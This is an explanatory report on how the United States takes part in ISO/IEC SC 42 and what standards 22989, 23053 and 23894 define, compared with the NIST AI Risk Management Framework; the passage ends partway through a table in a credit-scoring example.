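# The United States and the ISO/IEC Standards on AI Terminology, Machine Learning and Risk Management (22989, 23053 and 23894)

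## How the United States takes part in SC 42

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines basic AI terms, ISO/IEC 23053 (2022) describes the parts of a machine-learning system, and ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives organisations guidance on managing AI risk. All three are voluntary international standards, so a company has to follow them only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish the three standards together. ISO covers most subjects, and the IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national bodies, one for each country. The two organisations work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI.

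An American has chaired SC 42 from the start, and an American organisation runs its secretariat. But according to the public record, the people who drafted all three standards were mainly German, British, Canadian and Irish. American comments on the drafts are largely missing from that record.

### How a proposal becomes a standard

The stages below are where a country can act.

1. Somebody proposes a project. ISO's standard form, which ISO's *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems* follows, has one box for a national member body and another for a committee, a liaison organisation or some other proposer. So a country can propose in its own name, or it can persuade a working group to do it.
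2. The national bodies vote on whether to start. In SC 42 this ballot usually runs for eight or twelve weeks. A country can vote no, attach comments, or put forward a project editor, the person who will draft the text.
3. A working group writes successive working drafts. Its leader, the convenor, runs the discussion, and experts from the national bodies send in text.
4. The draft goes to the national bodies as a committee draft. They return comments, and the group settles them one by one, with the editor working the agreed changes into the text.
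5. The national bodies vote on a Draft International Standard, and sometimes on a final draft after it. Under ISO's rules a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard. Later reviews and amendments reopen it, and the cycle of comments and ballots starts again.

Developing a standard takes years. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee's own history, gives the timetable it set in 2019 for a standard on AI governance: a committee draft in April 2020, a draft standard that November, a final draft in August 2021 and publication in November 2021, though the standard came out in 2022.

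No country can block or pass a draft alone. Countries have most of their influence in steps 3 and 4, when they work out the wording. An editor has no extra vote but writes the text that everyone else comments on.

### The founding of SC 42

On 20 October 2017, IEC (2017) asked its standardization management board to ratify SC 42 as a new subcommittee. IEC attached Resolution 12, which JTC 1 had passed unanimously that month at its meeting in Vladivostok. Eighteen national bodies approved the resolution, including those of the United States, China, Russia, Germany and the United Kingdom. It gave the secretariat to "the National Body of the United States" and named Wael Diab as chair. It also noted that China wanted a vice-chair's post and had offered to host the first meeting.

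The founding papers of SC 42 do not confirm a 2017 slide deck's claim that the United States proposed the committee. They show that the secretary of JTC 1 submitted the request, and they trace the idea to an internal JTC 1 group on emerging technology. ILNAS's *Technical Standardization in support of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a briefing by Luxembourg's standards body, reports that this group surveyed 13 JTC 1 subcommittees and working groups in July and August 2017, then recommended that JTC 1 start work on AI. American delegates may well have pressed for it, and the United States was plainly ready to take on the secretariat.

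In the resolution, JTC 1 also recommended that two proposals for AI standards, already out to ballot before SC 42 existed, go to the new subcommittee if they passed. These were almost certainly 22989 and 23053. Both were SC 42's first foundational projects, and in October 2018 SC 42 reported to the JTC 1 secretariat on the comments submitted with their ballots. Neither the resolution nor the committee's history identifies who proposed either one. For 23894, the history records that a proposal on risk assessment, discussed at the October 2018 meeting in California, came from Germany.

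According to ILNAS, ISO's technical management board ratified SC 42 only on condition that it drop societal concerns and the existing JTC 1 work on big data from its programme. SC 42 asked for both back at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, and had them by May.

### Who speaks for the United States

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, is the US member of ISO and also represents the country in the IEC, through a US national committee. ANSI casts the vote, but a US technical advisory group works out the technical position. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), another private organisation, administers the group for SC 42, which is called INCITS/Artificial Intelligence.

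Industry representatives lead the committee. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a chair from CertientAI, a vice-chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft. In April 2024, INCITS listed 42 members, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and Oracle, two universities, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

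Five federal agencies were members of the US committee for SC 42: the Defense Department, represented by the National Security Agency; the Department of Homeland Security; the State Department; the Food and Drug Administration; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Members have a say in the common US position, but membership does not show what an agency said. There is no public record of a Defense Department contribution to any of the three standards.

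NIST has the clearest public role. In February 2019 an executive order directed federal agencies to help develop international AI standards that reflect federal priorities. In response, NIST (2019) published a plan that called for the government to play an "active and purpose-driven role". Its focus areas included concepts and terminology, the subject of 22989, and risk management, the subject of 23894. The plan shows that the government wanted to take part in this work, but it is not evidence that the government did.

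The one visible point of contact is SC 42's public workshop in 2022, where Elham Tabassi of NIST presented the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, then in draft, according to the programme in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO / IEC AI Workshop Series* (2022). SC 42's experts therefore had the chance to hear about NIST's approach before 23894 came out. But the workshop is an open event for outside speakers, and giving a talk there is very different from commenting on a draft standard.

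The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2019), which represents large technology companies, urged federal staff to take part in SC 42 consistently but warned the government against choosing which forum should write AI standards.

### Who held the drafting posts

The American posts in SC 42 are mostly administrative. According to Diab (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and the committee's history, the jobs relevant to the three standards were divided as follows.

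| Post | Holder | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of SC 42 | Wael Diab | United States |
| Committee manager (secretariat) | Heather Benko, ANSI | United States |
| Convenor, foundational standards group | Paul Cotton | Canada |
| Convenor, trustworthiness group | David Filip | Ireland |
| Project editor, 22989 | Wei Wei | Germany |
| Project editor, 23053 | Milan Patel | United Kingdom |
| Project editor, 23894 | Peter Deussen | Germany |

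The chair steers meetings and speaks for the committee in public, and the secretariat controls the calendar and the paperwork. ANSI runs the secretariats of both SC 42 and its parent committee, JTC 1. But neither post includes the right to decide a standard's text, and it was Cotton, Patel and Wei who presented 22989 and 23053 at the 2022 workshop.

The American role in drafting is easier to see in the big-data work than in 22989, 23053 or 23894. ANSI told NIST in 2019 that the United States had driven much of that work, and the posts Americans held support the claim. Wo Chang convened the big-data group, and David Boyd edited its overview and vocabulary standard and later succeeded Chang as convenor. Two other Americans edited early SC 42 reports. Orit Levin edited the one on trustworthiness, and Jutta Williams initially edited the one on bias. Americans held no comparable posts for the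 three standards, so if they shaped those texts, they did it through contributions and comments.

American companies may also have taken part through other countries' delegations. A multinational company can put its staff forward in any country where it has an office, so an American firm's employee in Munich can sit in the German delegation. SC 42's lists give each officer's country but not their employer, so they don't show whether Cotton, Filip, Wei, Patel or Deussen worked for an American company at the time.

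Foreign companies are also represented on the American side. When ANSI announced the new committee in January 2018, it described Diab, the American chair, as a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The 2024 members of the US advisory group included Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, along with Philips, Nokia of America and Mitsubishi Electric's laboratories. A person's country label in SC 42 identifies the national body that nominated them, but it is weak evidence of whose interests they have in mind.

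### What a recorded US position looks like

American positions are occasionally visible in the resolutions of SC 42's twice-yearly plenary meetings. SC 42 adopts these resolutions by consensus and records in them any country that objects or abstains. In 2024 the United States objected to five requests to open a ballot on a new project.

| Meeting | Proposed project | Countries objecting |
|---|---|---|
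| April, Seoul | Guidance on lightweight AI systems | United States |
| October, Versailles | Removing personal identifiers from machine-learning data | United States |
| October, Versailles | Framework for describing machine-learning models | United States, United Kingdom |
| October, Versailles | Reliability assessment of AI systems | United States, United Kingdom, Australia |
| October, Versailles | Data quality of generative AI output | United States, United Kingdom, Australia, Germany |

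ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 recorded the April objection in *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) and the other four in *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Neither document gives reasons. ITI had warned in 2019 against standardising AI technology too early, so the US group may have thought the projects premature, but this is only a guess.

All five requests went through, and at least three of the five projects went ahead over American objections. By October 2024 the lightweight-AI project was under way and SC 42 was adjusting its scope. A year later the committee listed model description and generative AI output quality among its new areas of work. In each case the resolution asked the committee manager, an ANSI employee, to launch a ballot that ANSI's own delegation had opposed. Running the secretariat did not ensure that ANSI got its way.

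Nor was the United States unusually obstructive. The United Kingdom lodged six objections at the October meeting, against four from the United States.

None of these votes concerned the three standards directly. The most closely related 2024 resolutions were two from April that set new timetables for amendments to 22989 and 23053, with publication planned for October 2026. Both passed without a recorded objection, which shows little more than that the United States accepted the schedule. In October 2024, SC 42 reappointed Wei and Patel to edit the amendments.

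The national comments on the drafts, with the working group's decision on each, would show which changes the United States asked for and which it got. No US ballot comments on 22989, 23053 or 23894 are public. SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login, and INCITS restricts access even to its group's annual report. An outsider can rule out the claim that Americans drafted the standards, but cannot tell how many of the sentences began as American suggestions.

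### The position in 2025 and 2026

The division of posts has barely changed. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) still lists Diab as chair and Benko as committee manager, and ISO says Diab's term runs to the end of 2027. Marta Janczarski of Ireland has replaced Cotton as convenor of the foundational group, and Filip still leads the trustworthiness group. Boyd, who leads the data group, is the only American among the convenors of the five main working groups.

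SC 42 grew from 22 participating members in January 2019 to 49 by September 2025, when it also had 26 observers. The American share of the vote has therefore fallen by more than half.

US government policy has become more openly competitive. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI Action Plan the following month, the Trump administration told the Commerce and State departments to use the US position in standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence, chiefly from China. ANSI had lobbied for its own model while the plan was being prepared, presenting itself in a March 2025 submission as coordinator of a "private-sector-led standardization system" (ANSI, 2025). The new policy gives federal agencies a stronger reason to take part, but ANSI still holds the US vote.

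In China, by contrast, the state leads the work on AI standards. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) describes how an institute under the industry ministry brought together more than two dozen companies, associations and academic bodies to write a white paper on the subject. The government's motives included both commercial gain and standing. Chinese officials felt they had missed the chance to help write the rules of the global internet, and they wanted to help write the rules for AI.

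How much influence this has given China in SC 42 is less clear than the rhetoric suggests. China reportedly leads 29 foundational AI projects, but the origin of that figure is unclear, and it is hard to reconcile with SC 42's own totals of 40 published documents and 61 active projects across all subjects and countries. China is far from dominant in the committee's lists of posts. It convenes one of the five main working groups, as does the United States. Of the 27 project-editor appointments that SC 42 renewed in October 2024, two went to China and two to the United States (both to Stephen Kwan), while Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan had four each. That count is partial because it leaves out newly proposed projects.

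Counting projects may be the wrong way to measure a country's success in SC 42. ITI argued in 2019 that success depends on the importance of the work a country's industry starts and on how much of its contributed text survives into the final drafts, and that raw numbers of proposals or participants are poor measures. This test is sensible, but it also suits a country that might have fewer proposals or participants than others. Nobody outside the committee can apply it to the three standards covered here.

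## What ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 define

ISO/IEC 22989 is a glossary followed by about 40 pages of explanation. ISO/IEC 23053 applies that vocabulary to machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Both standards are descriptive and set no requirements, so a company cannot comply with or violate them. They matter because other documents use the terms they define.

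### What counts as an AI system

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have defined. It defines AI as the field of research and development of such systems, so calling an individual system "the AI" is strictly incorrect under the standard.

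Taken alone, this definition is broad enough to cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. Only a note beneath it connects the system to AI techniques. But the breadth has helped the standard last. It came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and still covers chatbots because the definition lists "content" as an output. The standard also counts a translated text or a synthetic image as a "prediction", its term for the primary output of any AI system.

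The reference to human-defined objectives has aged less well. It echoes the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. In 2023 the OECD dropped "human-defined" and referred to explicit or implicit objectives, because a system can learn unstated objectives from its training data. The 2022 wording also fits awkwardly with the standard's own definition of an AI agent, which takes actions to achieve "its goals".

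ISO/IEC 22989 defines narrow AI as AI that handles defined tasks to address a specific problem. General AI handles a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level of performance", and the standard treats "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a synonym. By that wording, a current language model that writes code, translates and answers medical questions is already AGI. A note adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for a system that can do every task a human can. A contract that uses "AGI as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" will probably cover far more than its drafters intended.

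The drafters use "understanding" and "learning" throughout but say they do not mean to anthropomorphise AI systems. They use "knowledge" to mean organised information, without implying that the system understands it.

### Trustworthiness and human control

ISO/IEC 22989 defines a trustworthy system as one that verifiably meets its stakeholders' expectations. The standard discusses eight aspects of trustworthiness: robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness. It usefully distinguishes, for example, robust systems, which keep performing when conditions change, from resilient ones, which recover quickly after an incident.

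None of the eight has a threshold, so two companies can both call their systems robust after very different tests. It is also unclear whose expectations count. For example, a lender may want a credit score to be accurate above all, while an applicant may want it to be fair.

The standard reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. It calls a system that operates under such constraints "heteronomous". A driverless taxi is highly automated but not autonomous, because it cannot switch itself from carrying passengers to delivering parcels. The standard sets out six levels of automation, from none to full, and places autonomy above them all.

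Controllability is the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in a system's functioning. The other agent could be a machine, so a system can be controllable in this sense without any person controlling it.

### Life cycle and roles

The standard divides the life of an AI system into eight stages.

1. Inception: an organisation decides to turn an idea into a system and sets its objectives.
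2. Design and development: engineers build the system.
3. Verification and validation: testers check that it meets its requirements and suits its intended use.
4. Deployment: the organisation installs it where it will run.
5. Operation and monitoring: people use it, and the operator watches for errors.
6. Continuous validation: if the system keeps learning in use, the operator keeps testing it.
7. Re-evaluation: the organisation asks whether the original objectives and requirements still make sense.
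8. Retirement: the organisation shuts the system down or replaces it.

The order is not fixed. A poor result at re-evaluation, for instance, can send a system back to design.

The standard also names the parties involved.

| Role | What the party does |
|---|---|
| AI provider | Offers a platform, product or service that uses AI |
| AI producer | Designs, develops, tests and deploys such products or services |
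| AI customer | Uses an AI product or service, or passes it on to users |
| AI partner | Supplies related services, such as data, integration or auditing |
| AI subject | Experiences the effects of an AI system |

Regulators and policymakers form a sixth group, "relevant authorities". One organisation can hold several roles at once.

ISO/IEC 42001, the SC 42 standard for managing AI within an organisation, takes these roles from 22989. Auditors can certify a company against 42001, which requires the company to determine its role in relation to its AI systems. A company that sees itself only as a customer, when it is also a producer, may leave out controls it needs. ISO/IEC 23053 and 23894 also take their basic terms from 22989, so a vague definition in 22989 carries over into all three standards.

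### How 23053 describes a machine-learning system

ISO/IEC 23053 divides a machine-learning system into four parts: a task, a model, data and tools. In a spam filter, the task is classification, because the filter sorts messages into two groups. The model is the mathematical structure that assigns each message to one of those groups. The tools include the software that prepares the data, the learning algorithm and the metrics for judging the results.

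The standards distinguish four kinds of data. Developers fit the model with training data, compare candidate models with validation data and assess the final model with test data. The system processes production data once it is in use. ISO/IEC 22989 requires that test data not overlap with training or validation data, because testing a model on data used to develop it can overstate how well it will perform on new data.

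23053 distinguishes several kinds of learning:

- Supervised learning uses examples that already carry the right answer.
- Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without such labels.
- Semi-supervised learning combines labelled and unlabelled data.
- Self-supervised learning creates labels from the data, for example by hiding the next word of a sentence and asking the model to predict it.
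- Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour through rewards.
- Transfer learning reuses a model trained for one purpose in another.

One system can use several of these methods. Developers typically train a large language model by self-supervision first, then refine it with supervised examples and reinforcement learning.

The standard also describes a pipeline of six steps: data acquisition, data preparation, modelling, verification and validation, model deployment, and operation. The pipeline covers the middle of the 22989 life cycle, with no step for deciding whether to build the system or for retiring it.

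### An example: a customer-service assistant

Suppose an insurer licenses a pretrained language model from a developer, trains it further on old customer conversations, and then puts it on its website to answer questions about claims.

The developer is an AI producer, and if it sells access to the model it is a provider too. The insurer is the developer's customer, the producer of the finished assistant and its provider to policyholders. A contractor that connects the model to the claims database is an AI partner. Policyholders are users, which 22989 treats as part of the customer role, and they are also AI subjects because a wrong answer could cost them a payout. People whose old conversations went into the training data are subjects too, even if they never use the assistant.

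The pipeline runs twice, once at each company.

| Step | At the developer | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Gathers text, much of it from the web | Collects past customer conversations |
| Data preparation | Filters the text | Removes personal details and selects good answers |
| Modelling | Trains the model from scratch | Trains it further (transfer learning) |
| Verification and validation | Runs general performance and safety tests | Tests it on conversations held back from training |
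| Deployment | Offers the model to business customers | Connects it to the website |
| Operation | Runs the service and issues new versions | Monitors answers and complaints |

The labels all fit, but 22989 and 23053 work best when one organisation controls the whole process. The insurer cannot confirm that its test data are separate from the training data unless the developer discloses what it trained on. If the insurer's help pages were on the web, the model may have been trained on the answers.

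Evaluation is also awkward, because the standard defines "ground truth" as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data. That definition suits a spam filter, since a message either is spam or isn't, but a policyholder's question can have many good answers, and some fluent answers are wrong. The example tasks listed in 22989 include classification, regression and clustering, but not conversation.

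The assistant may also behave differently because the developer has replaced the model with a new version, even if the insurer has done nothing. The closest match in 22989 is re-evaluation, but the insurer has to know about the change before it can re-evaluate the assistant. The change does not count as "continuous learning", which 22989 defines as incremental training while a system is in operation.

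The roles do not determine who is responsible either. Both companies are producers, so if the assistant gives the wrong deadline for a claim, 22989 does not specify which of them should have caught the error. The two companies would have to settle that in their contract.

### National adoption

Thirty-five countries voted on the draft of 22989. In 2023 INCITS, which runs the US advisory group for SC 42, adopted the published standard unchanged as an American national standard. The adoption shows that the United States accepted the text as a whole, but not which parts Americans had asked for or opposed.

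The European edition of 22989, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), appeared in June 2023, and national standards bodies had until December to adopt it. There is also a 2023 European edition of 23053. Lithuania's standards body lists its adoption of that edition on its consultation page for *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), a draft amendment from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It is unclear whether INCITS has adopted 23053 as well.

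ISO/IEC makes 22989 available free of charge, which is unusual for an international standard and helps its vocabulary spread. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 unanimously supported a request to make the standard's first amendment free too.

### The amendments on generative AI

SC 42 has drafted an amendment to each standard to cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, code and other content. The amendment to 22989 is much larger. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the draft sent out for ballot, defines terms including "foundation model", "large language model", "prompt", "token" and "transformer". A foundation model is one that people can use for a wide range of tasks or readily adapt to them.

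The draft separates an AI model from the AI system that uses it, so the insurer can call the licensed product a foundation model and the finished assistant a generative AI system. It also describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The insurer could use this to supply its current policy terms without retraining the model. It would then do almost nothing in the modelling step but would still be a producer.

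The draft does not change the list of roles, so there is still no separate name for a company that adapts someone else's model. It does add text to the clause just before the list and new clauses just after it.

Some of the new definitions need work. The draft defines a prompt as input that gives "overarching instructions". This fits the insurer's standing instructions to its assistant but not a policyholder's question about when the money will arrive, yet the passage on retrieval refers to a "user prompt". The draft also defines a token as a unit that the model "treats as semantically meaningful", although language models routinely split words into fragments that mean nothing alone. These may be the kind of problems a ballot is meant to catch.

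The draft also adds two sentences on AI alignment, which it describes as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations. According to the distributor's summary of ISO/IEC's *Informationstechnik* (2025), the same draft under its German title, it covers hallucination (made-up content), jailbreaks that bypass a system's safeguards, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the input.

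ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), the draft amendment to 23053, is two pages long, which leaves little room to rework the pipeline for companies that build on other companies' models. The 22989 draft refers readers to 23053 for more on self-supervised learning and on generative adversarial networks, in which one part of a neural network produces samples and another classifies samples as real or generated.

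Both amendments were due for publication by 26 October 2026. They were ahead of schedule at first. SC 42 had planned to reach the committee-draft stage by October 2025, but ISO/IEC opened the later ballot on the draft amendments that August and closed it in November. Progress then seems to have slowed. In June 2026 ISO still listed the 22989 amendment as in development, and neither amendment was among the final drafts that ISO (2026) sent out for a vote in July. ISO can skip that vote, so publication in October was still possible. But a delay looks likely, because ISO and its European counterpart are processing the drafts in parallel and the European versions of both are forecast for 17 March 2027. It is unconfirmed whether either amendment met the deadline.

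No US vote or comment on the two drafts is public.

Publishing a new edition of 22989 will not update every standard that relies on it. ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition by date, and under ISO's drafting rules a dated reference covers only the edition cited. SC 42 would have to change 42001 before the new terms applied there.

### Keeping the vocabulary consistent

In August 2024 Canada's national body asked SC 42 to coordinate its terminology. In *Canada National Body Contribution* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), Canada warned that inconsistent terms confuse users and make standards harder to combine, particularly where AI overlaps with fields such as functional safety or data quality. Germany and France had raised similar concerns in April 2023. Canada wanted a process for checking terms at every stage of drafting, with 22989 and 23053 among the reference texts.

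ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 took a smaller step. After a short-term group discussed the idea at the October 2024 meeting in Versailles, SC 42 asked its foundational standards group to consider the material and report back for the April 2025 meeting. It also told its committee manager to consider adding terminology to the training for project editors. The United States did not object.

The vocabulary is growing. In April 2024 SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a proposed second part of 22989, on healthcare, and the United States again did not object. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025) was added to the work programme on 26 October 2025, but its subject is not public.

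The base text of 22989 is due for ISO's regular review in 2027, when national bodies say whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. SC 42 told its experts to start their own review 18 months earlier, which means between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The second amendment may have come out of that work. ANSI can use the 2027 review to formally request changes to the original definitions, including the one under which today's chatbots count as AGI.

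## ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations that develop, provide or use AI on how to manage the risks. It was published in February 2023 and adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management. NIST had released its AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF) on 26 January 2023 for much the same audience. An organisation can use the two together, partly because both draw on ISO 31000, but there is no good evidence that either was modelled on the other.

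### How 23894 adapts ISO 31000

ISO 31000 covers principles, then a framework for organising risk management within a company or agency, then a step-by-step process. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the same order and adds advice on AI only where SC 42 saw a need. In the European edition, ISO/IEC (2024), which reproduces the 2023 text unchanged, eight of the twelve passages on the organisational framework each consist of a single sentence referring the reader to ISO 31000, so a company that buys only 23894 is missing much of the guidance.

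ISO 31000 treats risk as a deviation, good or bad, from an organisation's objectives. A note in ISO/IEC 23894 says that some other standards, such as those on safety, use the word only for possible harm, and that this often causes confusion. Under the ISO 31000 definition, an organisation's choice of objectives also determines what counts as a risk. If a company cares only about profit, harm to outsiders counts mainly when it leads to fines or lost customers. ISO/IEC 23894 partly corrects for this by advising organisations to consider the effects on stakeholders and the environment.

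Of the eight principles in ISO 31000, three carry over with no AI-specific advice. The other five gain some:

- **Inclusion:** the people affected can help define what counts as fair and where a human should oversee the system.
- **Change:** some AI systems keep learning in use, and the law on AI changes often.
- **Information:** AI has a short track record, so developers should keep track of how others use their systems, as far as contracts allow.
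- **Human and cultural factors:** a system can interact with existing social patterns in ways that affect privacy, employment or human rights.
- **Improvement:** organisations should learn from other people's AI failures as well as their own.

The advice on the organisational framework is mainly for senior managers, who should name people with the authority to deal with AI risks and consider publishing the organisation's commitments. Some of the less obvious points are among the most useful, such as the warnings that staff may lose expertise as they rely on AI for decisions and that ready-made tools let people build systems they don't fully understand.

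The process then runs as follows.

1. The organisation sets the scope and context, including an inventory of where it develops or uses AI. It also sets its risk criteria, the terms on which it will later judge whether a risk is acceptable.
2. It identifies risks by listing its assets and their value, the sources of risk, possible events, existing controls and consequences.
3. It analyses each risk by assessing the consequences and their likelihood.
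4. It evaluates the results against the criteria and decides which risks need action.
5. It treats those risks, for example by removing the source or abandoning the project, and writes a plan for doing so.
6. It monitors and reviews the results, and keeps records.

Organizations consult stakeholders throughout the risk management process. ISO/IEC 23894 emphasizes running this process for each AI project and reporting serious problems and lessons to senior management.

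### The annexes and certification

Annex A of 23894 lists objectives an organisation might have for its AI systems, and Annex B lists common sources of risk. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* summarises both.

| Objectives (Annex A) | Risk sources (Annex B) |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Complexity of the environment |
| AI expertise | Lack of transparency and explainability |
| Availability and quality of training and test data | Level of automation |
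| Environmental impact | Machine learning |
| Fairness | System hardware |
| Maintainability | System life cycle |
| Privacy | Technology readiness |
| Robustness | |
| Safety | |
| Security | |
| Transparency and explainability | |

Annex C gives an example of how the risk process fits the life cycle in 22989. All three annexes are informative, which in ISO's language means they offer guidance and add no obligations.

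The main text of ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, written with "should", and sets no requirements, so no auditor can certify a company against it. The distributor's page for the European edition misleadingly carries a "Get Certified" notice with links to certification bodies. A company that wants a certificate needs ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. National standards bodies in 34 European countries had to adopt 23894 by August 2024, but companies did not have to follow it.

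### The NIST framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to produce a framework. The result, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary and free. It has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, and users choose how to achieve it.

| Function | Purpose | Example of an outcome |
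|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, responsibilities and culture | The organisation can keep an inventory of its AI systems |
| Map | Establish what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | Staff have identified the likelihood and size of each impact |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Staff have evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results |
| Manage | Prioritise the risks and act on them | Staff can deactivate a system that departs from its intended use |

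Govern applies across the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a single system. NIST expects most users to put Govern in place and then start with Map, but they can choose the order and leave out subcategories. ISO/IEC 23894 describes a more definite sequence.

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system does its job reliably, is safe, and can withstand attacks and unexpected events. The people responsible for it are open about it and answer for its results, and users can understand how it works and what its outputs mean. It protects privacy and treats people fairly, with harmful bias managed. The eight aspects of trustworthiness in 22989 include controllability and predictability, which NIST's list lacks, but not safety or privacy. 23894 includes safety and privacy among its objectives, so the two ISO texts together are closer to NIST's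 list than 22989 alone.

NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, when data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST sets no thresholds and no level of acceptable risk, but it says that if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the risks are manageable.

### What NIST took from ISO

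NIST cites its sources term by term. It defines an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs for a given set of objectives, and cites the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI and ISO/IEC 22989:2022. "Engineered" comes from 22989 and "machine-based" from the OECD. NIST dropped "human-defined", which both sources used to describe the objectives.

The NIST framework takes only part of its definition of risk from ISO. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and credits ISO 31000:2018 for the idea that consequences can be good or bad. But its account of harm, as a function of severity and likelihood, comes from the White House budget office's Circular A-130. NIST also specifies that harm can affect individuals, communities or the planet, so its definition, unlike ISO's, doesn't depend on the organisation's own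 objectives.

Other borrowings are more direct. NIST quotes the ISO 31000 definition of risk management word for word. "Residual risk", the risk that remains after treatment, comes from ISO Guide 73, a risk vocabulary that 23894 also uses. NIST takes its definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness from an ISO/IEC vocabulary of trustworthiness, but it does not cite 23894.

### The two crosswalks

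A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another. NIST published a draft crosswalk between the RMF and 23894, *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), on the day it released the RMF. NIST worked from the final draft of 23894 because the standard was not yet out. The US technical advisory group, INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, supplied a revised crosswalk dated 14 August 2025, and NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* now lists the 2023 version as superseded.

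The revision kept every match in the draft and added a few.

| RMF function | Clauses of 23894 matched in both versions | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership (5.2), integration (5.3), design of the framework (5.4) | Evaluation of the framework (5.6), general advice on the process (6.1) |
| Map | Organisational context (5.4.1), scope, context and criteria (6.3.2–6.3.4), most of risk identification (6.4.2), risk analysis (6.4.3), recording (6.7) | Identification of assets (6.4.2.2) |
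| Measure | Improvement (5.7), criteria (6.3.4), identification of controls (6.4.2.5), risk analysis (6.4.3), monitoring (6.6), recording (6.7) | Risk evaluation (6.4.4) |
| Manage | Implementation (5.5), improvement (5.7), risk treatment (6.5), monitoring (6.6), recording (6.7) | Evaluation of the framework (5.6) |

The most important addition is risk evaluation, the step in which an organisation decides whether a risk is acceptable. The 2023 draft left it out. The revision places it under Measure, but it fits at least as well under Manage, where NIST puts the decision on whether to go ahead with a system.

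Some other parts of ISO/IEC 23894 correspond only loosely to the NIST framework's functions. The clause on improvement concerns the organisation's whole approach to risk, whereas Measure is mostly about testing AI systems. Risk analysis is a single step in 23894 but falls under both Map and Measure.

The revised table on NIST's website lists one clause of 23894, 6.2 on communication and consultation, as having no match in the RMF. This is hard to accept, because the same table matches a clause on *establishing* communication and consultation to Govern, and the RMF has a whole category on engaging with outsiders. Clause 6.3.1 is not in either version of the table, although it has an obvious match in a subcategory of Govern that also recommends an inventory of AI systems.

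A bigger limitation is that both versions match clauses to whole functions, so a company that already follows 23894 can't use the crosswalk to find out which of the RMF's 72 outcomes it has missed. A crosswalk between the RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, which Microsoft supplied to NIST, goes through the subcategories one at a time.

### An example: unfair refusals in credit scoring

Suppose a lender plans to use a machine-learning model to score loan applicants. The lender worries that the model will refuse creditworthy people, and do so more often in one ethnic group than another. It decides in advance that the rate of wrongful refusals should differ by no more than three percentage points between groups.

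The lender then runs the model on past borrowers who repaid their loans. The model would have refused 8% of those in one group and 17% in the other. The gap is nine points, so the lender has to act.

| Step | Under 23894 | Under the NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Add the model to the AI inventory; review the law, the data and who is affected | Add the model to the inventory (Govern 1.6); document its purpose, setting and potential impacts (Map 1.1) |
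| Limit | Set risk criteria (6.3.4) | Set a risk tolerance (Map 1.5) |
| Identification | List assets, risk sources, events, controls and consequences (6.4.2) | Identify controls (Map 4.2) and impacts on people and groups (Map 5.1) |
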